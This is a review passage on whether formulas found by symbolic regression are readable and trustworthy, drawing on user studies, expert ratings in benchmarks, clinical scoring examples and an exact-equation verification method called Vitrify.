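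People who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested both abilities in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with 3,800 participants who used simple linear models to estimate apartment prices. People who could see a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. However, people who could see how the model worked were worse at detecting and correcting its large mistakes than people who could not, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. The models were linear and the participants were not experts, so the result may not apply to a physicist reading a learned formula.

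### What experts have judged

In the 2022 competition, an infectious-disease expert judged formulas that forecast COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York state. For each formula, the expert rated the statement "I trust this model" from 1 to 5. The final score combined this rating with accuracy and simplicity. uDSR won with 5.75, ahead of QLattice with 5.21, and PySR came sixth with 4.17. One of uDSR's formulas was a plausible linear model with a single interaction between variables.

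This is weak evidence about readability. Only one expert rated the formulas, and that expert co-wrote the study. The expert saw the program's name, accuracy and simplicity score beside each formula, so the rating was not independent of the other two parts of the final score. The published table gives only the combined scores. An EQL network competed but is not in the table, so there is no expert rating of a symbolic network. De Franca and colleagues acknowledge that comparing many formulas was hard even for an expert, who first had to decide what an interpretable model is.

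De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (2024) later turned the competition into a benchmark in *SRBench++*, with the same expert and rating scale. The models now had to forecast two weeks ahead, a period chosen after discussion with the expert. They argue that length is only one of many things experts consider when judging a formula.

In medicine, formulas need to be readable by people who are not mathematicians. *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores* (Aldeia, Romano and colleagues, 2025) used the genetic program Brush to rediscover two scores that hospitals use to spot patients in danger. The data covered 77 variables for 10,000 emergency patients. For one of the scores, which uses breathing rate, heart rate, blood pressure and age, Brush found a set of rules and formulas with 62 parts and a balanced accuracy of 0.99.

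Aldeia and colleagues read this model and found a probable artefact that its accuracy had not revealed. The last branch uses oxygen saturation, which is not part of the original score. Another branch subtracts heart rate from age, which may separate the patients well but has no obvious medical meaning. The researchers interpreted the model themselves and did not test it with doctors.

*Developing a novel Comorbidities Index for predicting 10-year mortality* (2026) suggests that clinicians could interpret one of its prostate cancer formulas, which has 31 parts. The formula divides one variable by the patient's smoking burden and another by their solvent exposure. If these are recorded as zero for people who never smoked or worked with solvents, the printed formula is undefined for many ordinary patients. GPLearn, the program that found the formula, normally avoids this by replacing a division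 by zero with 1, but a doctor with only the formula wouldn't know that.

Even a correct short formula may be impractical. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) notes that sparse models can still require calculations that nobody can do by hand at the bedside, and it builds checklists instead. *Introduction to using symbolic regression for interpretable machine learning in healthcare* says that the value of symbolic regression over other machine learning in healthcare "remains unproven".

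### Wrong formulas that look like laws

A common worry about learned formulas is that they look more certain than they are. People associate short equations with established science, so a reader may trust one that only fits the data well. In *Vitrify Exact Learning*, Irwin, Mathiasen and Etminan (2026) gave seven programs 1,101 exact values of the Fresnel integral, a function from optics, for x between 0.2 and 2. Each program returned a formula, and six of the seven fitted the data to within 3.4%. By x = 2.9, the error of every formula had reached between 27% and 167%. No finite formula made of sines, exponentials and logarithms equals this function, so the programs could only return approximations.

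One reply is that people can find errors in a formula by reading it, as with the oxygen term. Marcinkevičs and Vogt mention a case in which researchers used an additive model to predict the risk of death from pneumonia. The model's curves showed that asthma seemed to lower the risk, because hospitals had treated patients with asthma more intensively. A doctor who relied on the model could have sent those patients home. This reply is convincing when the reader is an expert who has time to examine the formula and suspects it may be wrong, but the apartment experiment suggests that it is much less convincing when the reader is an ordinary user.

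Another approach is to present formulas as hypotheses. Jacobson and colleagues report candidate equations ranging from long and accurate to short and rough, without naming a best one. De Franca and colleagues want programs to add uncertainties, plots and derivatives to the formula, and offer alternatives that fit equally well, so that users can choose the one with the most plausible behaviour outside the data. Presenting formulas this way makes them look less authoritative, but users still have to choose one.

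### Exact equations as a check

Irwin and colleagues, who work for the company that develops Vitrify, offer a third reply, which is to return nothing unless a formula passes a strict test. Their program first looks for a differential equation that the function obeys. For example, f = x/(1 + x), the ratio in the predator law, obeys x(1 + x)f′ = f. The Fresnel integral C(x) has no finite formula in the usual functions, but it obeys a short equation:

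xC‴ − C″ + π²x³C′ = 0

The program works in four steps:

1. It multiplies a general equation of this type by smooth functions that are zero at both ends of an interval, and integrates. Integration by parts moves the derivatives from the data to these functions, so the program never has to estimate a slope.
2. It solves for the coefficients and replaces them with exact numbers. For the Fresnel integral, 9.8696044… became π².
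3. It tests the exact equation on a part of the interval that it did not use for fitting, and compares the remaining error with the error it expects from the precision of the data.
4. It solves the equation with computer algebra and picks the solution that matches the data.

The third step adds a check of whether the error keeps falling as the values become more precise. With values of the Fresnel integral to 40 digits, the remaining error was about 10⁻³², and with 80 digits it fell to about 10⁻⁷². If the equation had been only approximately right, the error would have stopped falling at some point.

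Vitrify returned formulas for 371 of 389 noise-free tables of one-variable functions and nothing for the other 18. All 371 formulas were accurate both inside and outside the range of the data. PySR returned a formula for every table, but only 239 passed the same test, and another 42 fit the data but failed outside its range. The developers could see these benchmarks while they built Vitrify. Of 132 functions they generated after freezing the code, Vitrify recovered 50, and PySR recovered 23 with special functions added to its list.

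Irwin and colleagues grade their best results "verified", which they acknowledge is weaker than a proof. One verified result was false, and two other formulas had the wrong sign beyond a point outside the range of the data. Noise is a bigger limitation. Vitrify solved fewer than 1% of SRBench's Feynman problems at every noise level, and it returned no formula for any of 25 sets of real observations. It is therefore useful for calculated numbers, such as integrals or the results of precise simulations. An ecologist with field counts of predators and prey would still need the slower checks.
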